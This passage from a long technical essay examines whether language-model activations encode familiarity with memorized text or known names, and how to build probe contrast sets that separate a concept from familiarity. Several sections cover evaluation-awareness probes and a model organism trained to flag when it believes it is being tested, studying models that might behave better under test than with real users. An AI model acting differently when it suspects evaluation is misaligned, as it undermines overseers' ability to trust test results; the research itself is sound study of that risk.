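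The most informative audits used the deliberately contaminated models with 1.4 billion parameters. Their developers had picked a random part of the test file of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, and added it to the training data either 7 or 50 times. The remaining questions made an ideal reference set, and the nuisance classifier scored only 0.508 to 0.515. Braun tested each repetition count with the full record, about 44 words, and with the question alone, about 7 words:

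| Copies in training data | Text given to the model | Original p | p with baseline uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The other results make it doubtful that the p-value of 0.0075 reflects a real detection. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven, but neither audit with 50 copies was significant. With seven copies, the effects for the full records and the questions were in opposite directions. The result for the full records was also not significant before the placebo correction.

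That correction was the main problem. The placebo baseline varies with the random split of the reference set, but the permutation null does not include this variation. Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds and found that the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null.

On a normal distribution, p = 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above zero. In that audit, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times the null's, so their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} = 1.65$ times the null's. The result is then only 1.47 standard deviations above zero, which raises the p-value to about 0.07. Braun calculated 0.0745.

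Braun therefore reports no detection and concludes that it is still an open question whether transformers have a familiarity direction.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The most obvious difference is repetition. The MIT license probably appears thousands of times in the Pile, which includes a lot of code, while most of the texts in Braun's Pile audits appeared about once. But the PIQA audits were also negative, so repetition can't be the whole explanation unless 50 copies are still too few.

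The studies also used different definitions of memorization. Rupa and Andy selected passages to which the model assigned high probability. The PIQA questions were in the training data, but that doesn't mean the model can recite them. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* detects contamination by checking whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled order. A model can assign higher probability to the published order because it has learned which questions follow one another, even if it can't reliably recite any of them. A recitation test on the PIQA questions would show whether the audits failed to detect strong memorization or there was little to detect.

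The amount of familiar text the model had processed before measurement may also matter. Rupa and Andy recorded activations at the end of a passage, after a long stretch of familiar wording. A seven-word question may be too short to produce a similar state.

Predictability could account for both results. If the probes in the first study mostly tracked how predictable the text was, they would easily separate licenses from paraphrases but would barely separate two random groups of PIQA questions, unless training had made one group much more predictable.

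Finally, Braun's test could have missed a small effect. In simulations with 200 suspect texts, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about one to two percentage points, measured as the rise in accuracy from the embedding layer to the highest layer. But the simulations didn't include the full uncertainty in the baseline. With the uncertainty found in the PIQA audits, the effect would have to be about two to four points to be detected as reliably with the same number of texts. The audits used more texts, which makes smaller effects easier to detect, but real activations may be noisier than simulated ones.

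If the true effect were exactly as large as the one observed with seven copies, the corrected test would reach significance only about 43% of the time, assuming a bell curve.

The PIQA audits would be much less likely to miss an effect as large as the gaps of 19 to 35 points in the first study. They might still miss it if it were strongest in the middle layers and faded toward the end, because weights that rise with depth would partly cancel it. Otherwise, the audits are good evidence that 50 copies of a question did not leave a trace comparable to the one Rupa and Andy found for licenses.

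The results are therefore compatible. Some heavily repeated boilerplate produces activations that a probe can detect across passages, although an unknown part of that signal reflects the text's predictability or wording. There is no good evidence yet of a general signal for text that a model has merely seen. A contrast set with famous licenses on one side could be confounded whether the probe detects memorization or these other properties.

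### An experiment with known repetition counts

Answering this question requires texts that differ only in how often a model trained on them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released models trained on such texts. They inserted book passages, biographies, benchmark questions and other texts into the training data, choosing at random whether each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting these texts, they removed existing documents that matched them. They also trained a standard version of each main model on the same data without the insertions. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

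The standard version is a better control than an untrained network, because it has learned English and can find some texts more predictable than others. If a probe separates inserted from withheld texts in the standard model, the difference must come from the texts or from chance. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Measure loss and recitation for every text in both models.
2. For each repetition count, fit a probe to inserted and withheld texts from one source, such as book passages.
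3. Test it on new texts from that source and on other kinds of text, such as Wikipedia passages and biographies.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on the standard model and subtract its AUC.

Paraphrases would provide an especially clean test. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data, so neither the inserted nor the omitted sentences should be more natural or predictable before training. In Rupa and Andy's pairs, by contrast, the memorized sentence was always the famous original.

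Separating memorization from predictability requires one more comparison, in which researchers could match inserted texts with withheld texts that have the same loss in the model trained on the insertions. This matching undoes some of the randomization, because a withheld text with an equally low loss must be easier to predict to begin with. Researchers can measure how much easier by comparing the matched texts' losses in the standard model. They can then run the probe on the standard model's activations for the same texts to see how much of the separation between inserted and withheld texts this difference explains.

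If the AUC rises only at the repetition counts where recitation begins, the probe detects strong memorization. If it rises after one or four copies, the activations contain a weaker form of familiarity that recitation tests miss. If the separation disappears when the texts are matched for loss, predictability probably caused it. If a probe works on new book passages but not on biographies, the signal is specific to the kind of text rather than general.

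The experiment would need a few hundred texts at each repetition count. With $n$ test texts on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs about 410 texts per side to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.55, and about 2,600 to have the same chance of detecting an AUC of 0.52. Uncertainty in the fitted probe would raise both numbers. The higher repetition counts have fewer texts, because Wei and colleagues limited how many they inserted 256 times, but any signal should also be stronger there.

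Braun plans a similar experiment that would continue training Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M on benchmark questions repeated up to 32 times. It would include paraphrased questions and source documents as well as exact copies, and would estimate the fewest copies the test can detect. Since the PIQA audits found nothing reliable at 50 copies, a maximum of 32 may be too low, although a model might retain recently added text better. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text they saw only early in training, and that the same number of copies leaves a weaker memory in a larger training set. A repetition count is therefore meaningful only alongside the size of the training set and when the copies appeared.

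## Signals of known names and recently trained text

The evidence for a familiarity signal is much stronger for names than for whole passages. Probes can distinguish known names from unknown ones and, after fine-tuning, names learned early from names learned late. Neither requires the model to recite anything.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known study of familiar names used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

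$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j(h)\,d_j$$

Each entry in the list is a latent. The vector $d_j$ is the latent's direction, $a_j(h)$ is how active the latent is on this text, and $b$ is a constant. If a latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5, it contributes (3, 4) to the sum. Training minimizes the error of the reconstruction $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the number of active latents:

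$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a(h)\rVert_0$$

The penalty leaves most latents at zero on any given token, so researchers can often tell what a latent responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer with a latent, they add a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations.

### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 35,000 basketball players, movies, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about each one, such as a movie's director. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

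Every name came from a public database, so the models had probably encountered many of the "unknown" names during training without learning much about them.

For each latent, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often it was active on the last token of a name:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of names that activate latent $j$. A latent active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown names scores 0.8. To find a latent that works for every type of name, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A latent that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth therefore ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They chose a latent for unknown names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

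In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The known-name latent was active on 6% of 283 songs released after the training data ended, and the unknown-name latent was active on 53%. The difference is clear across many songs, but the unknown-name latent was inactive on almost half of them, so it is not a reliable test of a single name.

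The latents might simply track how predictable a token is. Ferrando and colleagues argue against this because the correlation between latent activity and token probability was at most 0.07 across a large sample of web text. But the known-name latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a signal that rare can't correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. If we treat the latent as simply on or off, its correlation of 0.067 implies that the tokens that activate it are more predictable than the rest by

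$$\frac{0.067}{\sqrt{0.006 \times 0.994}} \approx 0.87$$

standard deviations. Predictability could therefore still explain part of this latent's behavior. The unknown-name latent had a correlation of zero in the same model.

### Steering refusals and invented answers

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declines some questions about names it doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 such questions while steering with each latent. The unknown-name latent made it refuse almost every time, and the known-name latent slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the unknown-name latent made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. In another, the known-name latent made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name latent also increased refusals, but the known-name latent did not reduce them.

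These interventions were very large, about twice the length of the activation vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B and found that the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-name latent to a value near the top of its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Ordinary variation in this latent therefore seems to have little effect on refusals.

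It could still affect a contrast set, because it separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.75 on 800 held-out names, compared with 0.87 for the known-name latent.

### Familiar names in newer models

Researchers have since found similar signals in models newer than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with AUCs of at least 0.99. A measure of how concentrated the activations were separated famous names from obscure real ones with AUCs of at least 0.96, so the oddness of invented names can't fully explain the signal.

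Brzezinka sampled five answers from the smallest model about each of 42 famous athletes. A strict judge did not find all five correct for any athlete, and a more lenient judge passed six athletes. Familiarity was thus almost perfectly readable in a model that could rarely state the facts about a person, let alone recite a text about them.

A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tests twelve models, including Gemma-4 and Qwen3, on 1,440 real and invented Polish names. In the largest model of each family, probes separated real from invented names with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A baseline that used only the names' spelling reached 0.79, so spelling could explain much, but not all, of the separation.

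In the models with extensive Polish training, the probe's score also rose with a name's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation in one model from 0.10 to 0.28, which suggests the signal depends on how much text about a name the model was trained on.

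Brzezinka also computed a difference-of-means vector for Gemma-4-12B between famous athletes and obscure or invented ones. Adding the vector reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies for them. Subtracting it raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%.

Steering with such a vector can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a difference of means separated real from fake names in Gemma 2 2B with an AUC of 1.000, but steering with it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A vector's effect on refusals therefore doesn't reliably show whether it contains familiarity.

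### Traces of training order

*Fresh in memory* examines whether activations also show when a model learned a name. The researchers took question-and-answer pairs about 16,000 historical figures and replaced each person's name with a random alias such as "sjdhf", so that nothing from pretraining could identify the person. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each.

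The groups differed only in which people they covered. If each group had covered a different subject, a probe could have detected the subject instead of the training order. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject.

After fine-tuning the model, the researchers asked it a new kind of question, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations. They trained probes on 80% of the aliases from two groups and tested them on the remaining 20%. The model had trained on all of these aliases. The probes distinguished the earliest group from the latest with over 90% accuracy, but were less accurate for neighboring groups.

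The signal reflects more than recency. Retraining the model on an earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the direction, but training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it toward that end. After 30 further passes over all six groups mixed together, probes still separated the first group from the last with 63% accuracy, although the model had seen both equally recently.

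Several controls tested simpler explanations:

- **No training order.** Accuracy was 50% when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, when it had no fine-tuning, and when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels.
- **Activation size.** Later groups had larger activations at some tokens. At one token where the average sizes were equal, probes still reached about 70%.
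- **Other activation statistics and confidence.** The researchers selected training examples for the probe so that two groups matched on six activation statistics, including size, and separately on seven statistics of the model's output, including its uncertainty. In each case, accuracy at most of the last ten tokens was about the same as with a random selection of equal size.

If the model has a lower loss on recent data, a probe could detect that instead of training order, and this is harder to rule out. The blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that activations in the later layers of the same model predict how well it predicted the current token, with an $R^2$ above 0.6. Matching the groups on the probabilities of earlier tokens had almost no effect on the probe's accuracy at most positions, which is evidence against this explanation.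 However, matching on the model's sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so the probe probably relies partly on predictability.

The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, but always after fine-tuning. For pretraining, the evidence comes from probabilities rather than activations. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) compares the order of Pythia's training data with the probabilities the model assigns to those texts. The order of the first 70,000 training steps was still detectable after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$. But the test used 40,000 samples, so a p-value this small requires a correlation of only about 0.09, which is too weak to show much about when the model trained on any single text.

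### Two contaminated contrast sets

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for kindness and writes positive sentences about famous people, such as "Marie Curie treated her colleagues kindly". To avoid insulting anyone real, the researcher writes the negative sentences about invented people, such as "Maren Tolvik treated her colleagues cruelly". The difference of means will then include the known-name signal.

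The researcher can detect this by putting both sets of names into neutral sentences, such as "Marie Curie took the train on Tuesday" and "Maren Tolvik took the train on Tuesday". A direction for kindness should give both sets the same average score. In the two-factor example, where the fitted direction is $2u + 3v$, the famous names score 9 points higher in neutral sentences. The gap across the whole contrast set is 13, so the names account for about 70% of it.

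With this check, we can't tell whether the direction follows the familiarity of the names or their spelling, but in either case it follows something other than kindness. To count the familiar names on each side, we can ask the model for a few facts about each person, as Ferrando and colleagues did.

Replacing the invented people with obscure real ones wouldn't fix the problem, since Brzezinka's Polish models separated obscure people from famous ones almost as well. The known-name latent's activity can even differ between two names for the same thing. Che and Li found that it was more active on common names, such as the game title "Battlefield Play4Free", than on rare aliases, such as "BFP4F".

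When a contrast sets older text against newer text, the resulting direction may also encode the order in which the model trained on them. This could happen if a company fine-tunes a model on its 2024 reports and then on its 2026 reports, and a researcher uses the 2024 reports as examples of stability and the 2026 reports as examples of crisis. To check, the researcher can fit a probe to the same reports using the model from before either round of fine-tuning. If that probe separates the two sets, the separation comes from the texts themselves or from pretraining. An increase in separation after fine-tuning suggests that the fine-tuning contributed. The model saved between the two rounds is a worse baseline because it has trained on only one set of reports.

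Developers usually shuffle the data in ordinary pretraining, so an article's publication date is a poor guide to when the model trained on it, and the training-order signal is less likely to matter. But if the newer articles were published after the training data ended, they will contain more names that weren't in that data, and the known-name signal can affect the contrast instead.

### From names to passages

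These results don't show that whole passages share a familiarity direction. Ferrando and colleagues measured activations at the end of a name, and Brzezinka measured them at the end of a one-sentence question. Neither tested whether the signal persists through a paragraph or whether familiar prose without names produces it.

*Fresh in memory* also tested whether the model remembered specific training examples. It included every alias in both of two training stages but used different questions about it in each. Probes identified a question's training stage with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared after training on mixed data. The much stronger signal therefore comes from the alias rather than the text in which the model learned it.

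Even for names, models may not have a single familiarity direction. Galeone and colleagues built one direction from the activations on real and fake names and another from the model's output vocabulary. Both separated real from fake names almost perfectly, but the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only 0.11. In the larger Polish study, probes tested on both new names and a switch between Polish and English questions kept 98% to 100% of their AUC in the Polish models but only 74% to 93% in Gemma-4. Removing one familiarity direction from a contrast set's activations could therefore leave others in place.

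## Building a contrast set that separates concept from familiarity

Instead of removing familiarity from a direction after fitting it, a researcher can choose texts in which familiarity doesn't vary with the concept.

Some probes, for example, are trained to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This recognition worries safety researchers because the model might then behave better than it would with real users. The usual contrast set has benchmark questions on one side and real users' prompts on the other. The two sides differ in purpose, but also in format, topic and length, and probably in familiarity, since many models have trained on popular benchmarks.

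Within each side of a contrast set, the memorized and novel texts can be exchangeable, Braun's term in *Excess Separability* for sets that a reader can't tell apart. The two sides can't be, because they differ in the concept, which a reader can see. The following methods come close to exchangeability within each side in different ways.

### Draw both sides from one source

The easiest improvement is to take both sides of the contrast set from the same collection. To find a direction for permission, a researcher could use permissive and prohibitive clauses from the same published licenses, instead of pairing the MIT license with a newly written refusal. This keeps date, genre and formatting roughly constant. The two sides may still differ in familiarity, because programmers may copy the permissive clauses more often, so both still need a recitation test.

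Both prompts in a pair can also come from one template. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts with contrasts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". A template controls topic and format well, but it narrows the concept. The direction may respond to explicit statements about testing but not to tests that the model has to recognize from other clues.

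In all six models, the direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but the AUC fell below chance at several layers of some models. The conversations and questions came from different datasets, so the matching in the 16 pairs doesn't rule out format or familiarity as the reason for the separation.

A language model can serve as the common source too. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write clue lists for pairs of related words. "Money, finance, teller, account" points to "bank", while "money, finance, bonds, reserve" points to "treasury". Both sides share the recognizable style of machine-written text. The researchers discarded lists that gave away the answer, pairs that differed in length by more than two tokens, and near-duplicates. About 130 of every 500 pairs passed all the filters.

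One of their filters is risky to copy. It kept only material that a classifier could separate with an AUC of at least 0.70 using the model's activations. Familiarity also makes texts separable, so in another contrast set this filter could favor the confounded examples.

### Assign texts to training at random

A researcher who controls training can choose at random which texts the model trains on. Randomization balances every property of the texts on average, including those nobody measured, but some differences remain by chance. If half of all texts have some trait, the share with that trait will typically differ by about 7 percentage points between two groups of 100 texts.

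Researchers should make the random choice separately on each side of the contrast set, for example by picking half of the permissions and half of the refusals, so that both sides have exactly the same share of training texts.

The Hubble models make this possible without any new training. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted at random include questions from MMLU, PIQA and three other standard benchmarks, so a researcher can get familiar and unfamiliar test questions from the same pool.

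The number of copies determines which kind of familiarity the set contains. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on that passage, but exact recitation increased only with 16 or more copies. Texts with four copies are therefore useful for studying weak familiarity, and texts with 16 or more for studying memorization.

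Random insertion also has drawbacks. A famous text on the web comes with quotations, commentary and near-copies, which an inserted text lacks. Inserting some texts can also change how a model handles the withheld ones. For example, training on some questions from WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, lowered the Hubble models' accuracy on the questions left out.

### Commission matched new items

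A researcher who didn't train the model can have people write new texts to match the familiar ones. GSM1k, for example, is a set of 1,000 math problems written to match GSM8K in human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of the answers. *Excess Separability* notes that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, describe how to write and check such a set. They worked on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each new question, they recommend starting from a randomly drawn original. They used no language models for the writing, which kept machine style out of the new set. Then they ran four tests:

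- Three models trained before TruthfulQA's release answered both sets, to check that the questions were equally hard. No model showed a significant difference.
- A classifier based on the language model BERT tried to tell old questions from new ones. It was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.
- People saw two old questions and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.
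- A permutation test compared how similar the questions within each set were in meaning.

A set had to pass all four tests at the 5% level. Passing doesn't prove that the sets match, because a small test can miss a real difference. For one of the three older models, the uncertainty in the difficulty gap was 8 percentage points. The researchers also revised the questions using a BERT classifier that highlighted telltale words. A set revised this way may pass a BERT test more easily than another kind of test, so the final check should use a method that was not used in the revisions.

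A benchmark's original selection process can be impossible to repeat. TruthfulQA discarded many draft questions because a version of GPT-3 answered them correctly. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues matched only the questions that had not been filtered this way. Copying the style of the filtered questions without the filter would have produced an easier set.

New questions can also end up in training data once they are published. Parts of this set went online in January 2024, so only models whose training data ended earlier are guaranteed not to have seen it. Among 20 models, some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. If only one side of a contrast set uses public questions, the resulting probe or steering vector could pick up whatever causes that gap.

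### Use held-out parts of the same corpus

Some developers set aside part of a corpus before training. If they choose that part at random, it matches the training part in source, date and processing, with no extra work for the researcher. The Pile's held-out texts are the most common example.

Removing duplicates can make the training and held-out texts differ. Wang and colleagues, in *CheckMIABench*, give the example of a rare document that appears twice in a corpus. If both copies fall in the training part, the developer deletes one, but if both fall in the held-out part and the developer checks that part only against the training data, both remain. Repeated documents are then more common in the held-out part. They cite a study in which a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on texts split and filtered this way.

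*SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference, describes a related problem with code from GitHub. So much of the held-out code overlapped with the training data that removing the overlapping files left mostly unusual ones. A bag-of-words classifier could distinguish these from training files with an AUC of 0.68. The solution is to remove duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it.

Text written after a model's training data ended cannot have been in that data. Its new topics and names make it unsuitable for membership tests, but they do less harm in a contrast set if the researcher uses recent text equally on both sides. If half of the permissions and half of the refusals are recent, date is correlated with familiarity but not with permission.

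### Rewrite both sides, never one

Paraphrasing a memorized text removes most of the familiar wording but keeps nearly the same meaning and leaves the subject as familiar as before. Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of invented biographies, and the models could still supply personal details about the people. So a paraphrase of the MIT license is probably more familiar to a model than a license with new terms.

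Rewriting also adds the rewriter's style. If a language model rewrites only the refusals, a refusal direction may partly detect machine-written text. Having the same model rewrite both sides with the same instructions gives both sides that style.

Even a careful rewrite can change a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models whether prompts came from a test or from real use. Replacing the prompts with neutral paraphrases significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of the models.

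Probes trained on the original prompts did much better, with AUCs of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of prompts they had not seen. Exact wording is therefore unlikely to explain their success, but subject matter still could, because the rewrites were meant to preserve it.

### Fill all four cells

A crossed design balances familiarity by using equal numbers of four kinds of text: memorized with the concept, novel with the concept, memorized without it, and novel without it. The same design works for any other unwanted property, such as format.

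Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format and purpose of prompts independently, which gave four groups. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the casual user queries came from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations. For user queries in a benchmark format, Devbunova used the model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite queries as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

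Devbunova then fitted two probes to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary user queries, the usual contrast. The other learned from all four cells. At layer 24, they classified these shares of the prompts as evaluations:

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
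| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User queries | Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user queries | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe sorted prompts almost entirely by format. Length doesn't explain its errors well, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of its two groups of training prompts. Formal or machine-written style doesn't explain them well either, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the queries in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

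The rewriting introduced one artifact that hid part of the format effect. Some rewritten questions included an answer, and before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations.

The usual probe made the same error on the rewritten queries, which Llama 3.1 can't have memorized because their wording came from DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model. Format therefore explains the error better than memorization of benchmark questions does.

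Familiarity may still have contributed to the direction. The original benchmark questions could have scored higher than the rewritten queries, and a yes-or-no classification would hide the difference. The format is also familiar, since language models see many multiple-choice questions in training. To measure the effect of memorized items, a researcher would need to compare public benchmark questions with new ones in the same format, such as GSM8K with GSM1k.

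### What crossing leaves uncontrolled

The crossed probe's apparent success, at 7.2%, is not directly comparable to the usual probe's result because the two probes were tested differently. Devbunova trained the crossed probe on 80% of the prompts, including rewritten queries, and tested it on the rest. The usual probe was trained without any rewritten queries.

Each cell also came from its own dataset or process, so the crossed probe could have succeeded without detecting purpose. It could have learned the topics of ShareGPT, which supplied all the real-use prompts, or learned to recognize MuTual's opening lines, which were shorter than the other prompts. Only the rewritten queries were machine-written, so the probe could also have identified them as real use by DeepSeek-V3's style. Rewriting the benchmark questions with the same model would have removed that clue.

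Nayan and colleagues gave the same four groups of prompts to language models and asked which were evaluations. Across 32 runs, the best AUC was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.491, about chance. Either the crossed probe read information that the model doesn't use in its answers, or it learned to recognize the datasets. Filling each cell from at least two datasets and keeping one of them out of training would help determine which explanation is right.

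Crossing can't correct a bad label either. All these studies label a prompt by where it came from, but a model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and a real user may be testing the model. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to label each prompt by what the model believed. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated.

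The model added the symbol to 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of real conversations from WildChat, and only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The symbol is an imperfect label for tests, because the model mainly added it to exam-like questions and seldom to prompts that tested the model's intentions.

None of the ten probes predicted the symbol reliably. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four datasets, and the four built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of those four reached 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark, but it may have detected only the opening word of each prompt. Every prompt in that benchmark began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

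### Checking an evaluation benchmark for memorization

Few studies of evaluation awareness check whether the model has memorized the test prompts. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) is an exception. An earlier study had left out Qwen 2.5 over contamination concerns, so Manek ran two checks on the benchmark used to test the probes. The benchmark has 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half about evaluation and half about deployment.

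For the first check, Manek gave 11 models the first 60% of each of 50 questions and compared their continuations with the real endings using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "The cat sat on the mat" and "The dog sat on a mat" share four of their six words in order, so they score 0.67. The models' average scores ranged from 0.114 to 0.158, too low to suggest widespread recitation.

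The second check divided each model's perplexity on 100 of the questions by its perplexity on 100 other questions from the same dataset. Memorization should push this ratio below 1, but it ranged from 1.18 to 6.31. Neither check gave any sign that the models had memorized the benchmark's wording.

The perplexity check is weaker than it looks. With a well-matched comparison set and no memorization, the ratio should be near 1. A ratio of 6.31 means the benchmark questions were much harder to predict for other reasons, and that difference could hide some effect of training. Manek also acknowledges that the two sets of questions overlap. The completion scores varied widely between questions, so a low average doesn't rule out that a few were memorized.

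Manek notes that the models could still be familiar with the subject from general writing about AI evaluation, which neither check would detect. Each check also gave only one figure for the whole benchmark. Separate figures for the evaluation and deployment questions would be more useful, because a difference in familiarity between them could raise a probe's AUC.

### A plan for 400 texts

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for permission in a particular model. The set needs 100 texts in each cell:

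| | Permission | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Memorized** | 100 published clauses | 100 published clauses |
| **Novel** | 100 rewrites of those clauses | 100 rewrites of those clauses |

The memorized refusals are the hardest to get. Nobody can write them to order, because changing a memorized permission into a refusal produces a new text. But familiar prohibitions exist, such as the notice in many books that forbids copying any part of them. The researcher could proceed as follows:

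1. Collect several hundred permissions and several hundred refusals from the same kinds of documents, such as licenses, copyright notices and terms of service. Keep only one of any group of near-copies.
2. Run the recitation test on all of them. From the clauses that the model recites, choose 100 permissions and 100 refusals with similar lengths and document types.
3. Have one language model rewrite all 200 with the same instructions, preserving meaning, format and length. Replace any rewrite that the model under study can recite.
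4. Ask two people to label every text as permission or refusal, without telling them which texts are rewrites.
5. Set aside 30 permissions and 30 refusals for testing, along with their rewrites. An original and its rewrite must never end up on opposite sides of this split.

Machine style appears only in the novel row, but equally in both columns, so it cancels out of the average difference between permission and refusal. The same set would work poorly for finding a memorization direction, because every memorized text is a published original and every novel one is machine-written.

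For each text, the researcher should record:

- its cell, its source and date, and the original it was rewritten from, if any;
- who or what wrote it, including the model and instructions for a rewrite;
- both people's labels;
- its length in tokens, its format, and any names or quotations in it;
- its recitation results, its membership scores and any count in public training data.

The researcher should fix the rules for discarding the set before fitting any direction. These four are reasonable:

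- **Recitation.** Discard the set if the shares of permissions and refusals that the model recites differ by more than 5 percentage points. In the two-factor model, a gap of 5 points leaves a cosine of at least 0.97 with the concept, even if memorization has five times the effect of the concept.
- **Predictability.** Within each row, compute the AUC of the Zlib score between permissions and refusals. With 100 texts in each cell, chance alone should keep it between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. Discard the set if either row falls outside that range. A pass is only moderate reassurance, because this check would miss a true AUC of 0.61 about one time in five.
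- **Surface features.** Train a classifier to predict permission from length, punctuation, digits and document type alone. Discard the set if it is right more than 57% of the time on texts it has not seen, using cross-validation over all 400. That is about two standard errors above chance, counting each original and its rewrite as one text.
- **Labels.** Replace any text on which the two people disagree, together with its partner. Discard the set if they disagree on more than a tenth of the texts, because the concept is then too vague to test.

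If the set fails, the researcher can replace texts once and repeat the checks. Replacing texts until every check passes would favor a set that passes by luck.

If the model recites only 60 suitable refusals, every cell should shrink to 60, which widens the range of results the checks could produce by chance. If it recites almost none, the researcher can't fill the memorized row, but can instead use 200 new permissions and 200 new refusals from the same writers. This avoids the difference in memorization but doesn't test whether the direction works on memorized text.

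## Testing whether a fitted probe follows the concept

Researchers often have to judge a probe that someone else fitted. Held-out texts usually share the flaws of the contrast set, so it is more useful to test the probe on texts chosen to separate the concept from familiarity.

Truth probes are a good example because people write true statements more often than false ones, so truth and familiarity tend to be correlated. Researchers have also tested these probes in several ways that are relevant to this confound.

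### Texts where concept and familiarity disagree

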